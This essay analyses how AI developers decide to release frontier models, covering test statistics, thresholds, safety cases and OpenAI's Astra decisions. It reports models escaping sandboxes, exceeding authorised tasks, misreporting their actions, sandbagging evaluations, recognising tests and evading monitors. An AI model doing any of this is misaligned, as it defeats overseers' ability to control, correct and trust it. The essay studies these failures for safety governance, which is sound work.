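The premises that capability is uncertain and that the developer is best placed to study it are hard to dispute. Whether severe harm is possible depends on the system, and a small program that sorts photographs does not need weeks of quarantine. The weakest premise is that isolation works without too great a sacrifice, since models escaped their test environments at three organisations in one summer, and competitors may not wait.

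OpenAI has adopted a limited version of the presumption. In December 2025, it announced that it was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, OpenAI may also treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

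Taken literally, the presumption would keep every system in quarantine forever, because no finite series of tests can prove that a system will never do harm. The practical answer is to accept a lower standard of proof. Under its framework, OpenAI may deploy a model if the risk left after all the safeguards is acceptable with a margin for error. This is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide what "acceptable" means. Before it sees any results, a laboratory should write down what evidence would clear a system, so that it can't easily lower the standard to meet a launch date or keep raising it whenever the system passes.

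False alarms also do more harm than the argument suggests. A laboratory that holds back a harmless system delays medical research and denies security tools to people who defend hospitals. Safeguards on a released system do similar harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned its safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

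A useful system must also act on the world eventually. A model that designs drugs in a sealed box helps nobody until people read the designs and make the drugs. Testers also learn less from quarantine the longer it lasts, and Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview only after letting its staff use the model. These are good reasons to leave quarantine in small steps, but a short quarantine is still worthwhile because it can catch blatant failures.

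### How much a passed test should reassure anyone

Suppose that 2% of systems like the new one are dangerous, and that harmless systems pass a safety test 95% of the time. The value of a pass then depends on how often dangerous systems pass too. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system which passed is dangerous:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass).

Suppose 200 of 10,000 such systems are dangerous. If dangerous systems pass the test 20% of the time, 40 of them pass, along with 9,310 of the 9,800 harmless ones. The chance that a system which passed is dangerous is then 40 / 9,350, or about 0.4%, roughly a fifth of the 2% chance before the test.

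If dangerous systems also pass 95% of the time, 190 of them pass along with the same 9,310 harmless ones. The chance that a system that passes is dangerous is then 190 / 9,500, or 2%. This is the same as before the test, so the laboratory has learned nothing from the result.

In the informative version of the test, 160 dangerous systems and 490 harmless ones fail, so a system that fails has only about a 25% chance of being dangerous. The laboratory should still investigate every system that fails, because 25% is a very high chance of releasing something dangerous.

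Evaluation awareness makes repeated testing less useful. Suppose half of the dangerous systems recognise the test and pass it as often as harmless systems do, while the rest pass 20% of the time. One pass then lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 2% to about 1.2%. A second test with the same weakness lowers it only to about 1.1%, because most of the dangerous systems that passed the first test are ones that can recognise it. If none of them could recognise the tests, and the results were otherwise independent, two passes would lower the chance to 0.09%. After one pass, a laboratory should therefore look for a different kind of test before repeating the old one.

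These numbers are all hard to obtain. Researchers have no population of similar systems from which to calculate the 2%. If the true figure were 20%, a system that passed the informative test once would still have a 5% chance of being dangerous. Researchers can estimate how often dangerous systems pass by training a known fault into some models and counting how many the test catches, but a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

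The probability alone doesn't settle the decision. If p is the chance of danger, L the cost of releasing a dangerous system and B the cost of holding back a harmless one, releasing is better on average when

p × L < (1 − p) × B.

If the chance of danger is 0.4%, the system is worth releasing unless a false clearance is more than about 230 times as bad as a false alarm. At 2%, the limit is 49 times. If a false clearance were 100 times as bad, the laboratory should release the system after the informative test but hold it after the useless one, even though both tests gave the same result. For harms on the scale of an epidemic, the ratio could be in the millions, and no test now available would be enough by itself to justify release.

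### Thresholds

Few companies publish probabilities like these. Instead, companies set thresholds, which describe dangerous abilities and the safeguards each one requires. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies based on it.

OpenAI's framework covers risks of severe harm, including any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It divides cyberattack risk into three tiers. A model in the lowest tier helps about as much as public resources do, or gives some technical help with known methods. A model in the middle tier lets small groups carry out attacks they previously lacked the people or skill for. The top tier uses the same definition as the "Critical" level that OpenAI applied to Astra.

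OpenAI decides in advance what test scores would suggest that a model has reached a new tier. The tests are substitutes for the real harm, so OpenAI uses some of them to rule out a threshold but does not take a high score on them as proof that the model has reached it. Suppose that any model able to break into a well-defended bank could also break into an undefended practice network. A model that fails on the practice network, after a serious attempt to elicit its abilities, is unlikely to threaten the bank. If it succeeds, someone has to run harder tests, because it may still be far from threatening the bank.

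This approach conflicts somewhat with another of OpenAI's principles, that a single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on capability, which can't rule anything out by itself. The gap in difficulty between the easy test and the dangerous task must be wider than any improvement the laboratory expects from better tools and prompts, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that gap. OpenAI therefore adds outside experts and more expensive tests, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement.

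### "It cannot do harm" and "it is contained"

Some developers go further and write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not enable a severe attack when customers use it through our website", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

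A good safety case reveals assumptions that a list of test scores would hide. Its main weakness is that it is usually written by the developer, who wants to release the product and can find supporting evidence for almost any claim. Paying an outside reader to look for gaps would help. OpenAI's framework requires a similar document that justifies accepting a model's risks and states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

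A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a particular harm, or that it could but something will stop it. People may call the system safe for either reason, but the two arguments fail under different conditions.

"It cannot do harm" is a claim about the model. If true, it holds even when someone steals the weights or connects the system to the internet, but only until someone finds a better scaffold or trains the model further.

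The claim that a model is contained applies to one installation. It can become false in an afternoon if an engineer changes a network rule or copies the weights to another server, even though the model has not changed. Before July 2026, OpenAI could have argued fairly convincingly that the sandboxes in which it ran ExploitGym would contain a model, since it had tested them.

Suppose an algorithm spends six months in a sealed machine, the seal holds, and nothing bad happens. This is evidence that the containment works, but it provides very little evidence about what the algorithm could do outside. A manager who releases the algorithm because of its clean record is treating evidence about the containment as evidence that the algorithm is safe.

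A developer can also argue that a system is able to do harm and free to do it, but would not. This claim about the system's disposition depends on tests that the system may recognise. Developers increasingly need this argument because capable models are able to do harm, and serving customers makes strict containment impractical.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and consultation of expert opinion, OpenAI decided it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced this the next day. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing, and planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay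 spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

The evidence became much stronger over the next three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material during training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system, it found more unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

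These successes are strong evidence, because a model can't break into a browser by luck or by misunderstanding the task. But the definition of Critical refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and the published examples involve only a few kinds of software. OpenAI therefore went somewhat beyond its direct evidence when it placed Astra at that level on 1 September. This was the right direction to err in, because the designation brought stricter safeguards.

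OpenAI released the model two days later. Under OpenAI's rules, "Critical" means that the company needs stronger safeguards during development and before release, not that the model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI judged that it had those safeguards.

| Part of the judgement | OpenAI's evidence or measure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Working attacks on a well-defended browser and operating system | Better tools may reveal more |
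| Disposition | No attempts on bait targets, against 56% of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra readily recognises tests |
| Access | A small group of testers gets the advanced security abilities first | Attackers may pose as defenders |
| Safeguards | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra can sometimes evade monitors |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches accounts for suspicious patterns, so the refusals only have to hold off attackers long enough for those measures to detect them.

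The monitors are the most doubtful part of the case. They rely partly on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so undetected. It could also evade OpenAI's internal monitors in some sabotage tasks.

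OpenAI replies that these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is relevant evidence about Astra's disposition, but the monitors exist in case a model's disposition has been misjudged, and they would be least useful against a model that really was trying to hide something.

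Outside evidence on disposition was also less favourable. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a UK AISI finding that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated, unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. The institute and OpenAI tested different situations, so their results don't contradict each other, but the institute's result shows that a perfect score on one set of bait targets is a weak basis for a general claim about how a model behaves.

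### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved the release at the end of September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and exceeded its authorised tasks without checking back.

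The new version was better at finishing difficult work. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Persistence is useful when a model meets a confusing error message, but dangerous when someone has deliberately withheld a permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off.

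OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical designation but withheld its successor because of the successor's disposition. A rule based only on capability would have treated the two alike. OpenAI kept the successor's underlying model for further work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took the stronger step of deactivating the unreleased research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

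Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. That is a sensible way to protect customers, but the July attack came from models inside the company. An unreleased model therefore still needs the same isolation and monitoring as a dangerous one for as long as staff are running it.

### Chemical and biological thresholds

A laboratory can test a model's hacking ability by letting it hack something. But it can't let a model make a biological weapon, so it has to use exams, planning exercises and the opinions of specialists to infer whether the model could.

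In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical or biological weapons. It released the model under a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, without having determined that the model needed them. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra in August 2026, but within a month it replaced its doubt with direct evidence from an experiment, and Anthropic had no comparable experiment to run.

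In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still concluded that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. This may well be correct, since helping experts with known methods is easier than inventing new ones. But a threshold defined by novelty is difficult to test, and the company that has to pay for the extra safeguards also decides whether the help is novel enough.

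OpenAI draws a similar line in its framework. The middle tier covers help that would let novices create known threats, and the top tier covers help that would let experts develop highly dangerous new ones. OpenAI measures the help to novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model can't appear harmless merely because other AI models already offer the same help.

Containment is also a weaker defence here. A sandbox can stop a model from attacking a server, but dangerous instructions reach people through the model's intended output. The safeguards have to control who may ask and what the model will answer.

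### What the 2026 pauses cost

A laboratory that isn't ready to decide can stop and wait. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this several times in 2026, and the delays ranged from days to months.

| When | Company | What it held back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About four months |
| Summer | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
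| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November to January | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI said its summer measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who estimate that the computing for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of this size. The new monitoring is a continuing expense, and OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

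The September pause followed another failure of isolation. Mint reports that a model in training that OpenAI had meant to keep offline reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then set teams of agents to attack its defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying they found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training.

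Eleven days were therefore enough to find and repair serious weaknesses, so the short delay was worthwhile. The repairs don't show that the environment is now secure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

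Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company would use the time to move technical staff to safety work and build systems that better protect its weights from theft. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

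Outsiders have difficulty checking such claims. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had also mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could confirm the dates, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

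The company's shares rose about 7% that morning, though an index provider was adding the stock on the same day, which forced some funds to buy it. One day's price is poor evidence that caution benefits a company, but it is slight evidence against the idea that markets make every delay impossible.

### Competitors and rediscovery

Holding a system back does less good if someone else soon builds another like it. Laboratories use similar chips, training methods and published research, so they are likely to reach similar results on their own. Suppose three competitors each have a 10% chance per month of matching a dangerous capability. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so within six months is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

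The delay can still be useful if defenders spend it repairing flaws. OpenAI reported the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during its benchmark test to the software's maintainers. A competitor's model can't later exploit a flaw that defenders repaired during a quarantine.

A restriction on a closed model matters roughly until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months. CAISI put the gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro at about eight months. By Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models would catch up during a delay as long as the one Anthropic imposed on Mythos. Both estimates are of general ability, so the gap may be longer or shorter for a specific dangerous skill.

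Such calculations have already led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change fits the company's founding argument, quoted in Lawfare as a "calculated bet" that safety-focused laboratories should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming anyway.

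The argument has some force, because a careful company that stops alone may only hand its customers to a careless one. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest and the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Every competitor can use the same reasoning, and then none of them stops. Nine months later, Anthropic did choose to delay its next model, so the weaker promise has not ended voluntary restraint.

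Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He expects large benefits from powerful AI, does not want authoritarian states to build it first, and believes that careful developers can make its risks very small. He still wants to slow down, and he proposes laws requiring risk assessments, independent testing and limits on using AI to build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that the risks can be made very small.

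In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

Their disagreement is largely about how long the missing work will take. Six weeks is useful for protecting weights or rebuilding a sandbox, because engineers know roughly how to do these things. It is very little time to learn how to verify the disposition of a system that can recognise tests, which nobody yet knows how to do. If a laboratory is waiting for that, Lifland is probably right that it can't wait alone. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national requirements based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). These would at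 least apply to every American competitor at once.

### Staged access

A developer can move a system from the sandbox to general release through staged access, giving it to a few people first, watching what happens, and adding users and permissions as the evidence accumulates. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers and then to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue, while ordinary users got a version that refuses such work.

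The size of each stage matters. If a system does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks, a first stage of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly not reveal it. A second stage of 100,000 tasks would produce one incident on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one. A developer that went straight from 1,000 tasks to ten million would expect about 100 incidents, and many of them might happen before it understood the first.

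This benefit disappears if nobody notices the early incidents, so the small stages need closer monitoring than the final one. The developer must also be able to return to an earlier stage, for example by withdrawing a permission. A company can no longer do this once it has published its weights.

The first users also differ from later ones. Professional testers may be better than the public at finding dangerous abilities, but they won't act like a tired office worker who approves every request an agent makes. Each stage should therefore add new kinds of users and tasks as well as more of them.

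### When to decide again

A clearance applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools, users and safeguards. Changing any of these can make the clearance out of date, even if the weights stay the same. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games with one scaffold than with another, so a laboratory that had cleared it based on the lower score would have cleared a less capable system than the one its customers could build.

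OpenAI has to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. The second rule matters more because a developer can connect a model to a company's email in a day.

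Risk can also change during a single task. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says OpenAI was wrong to rely on an assessment made at the start of the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. He argues that whenever a long-running system gains a capability, someone should reassess what it can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

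People can't review every program an agent installs, so software has to make most of these checks. A laboratory could let an agent read files and run calculations freely, but require a new decision when it obtains a password, contacts an unfamiliar computer or starts another agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did all of these things over several days, and stopping them at the first password would not have required knowing what they intended.
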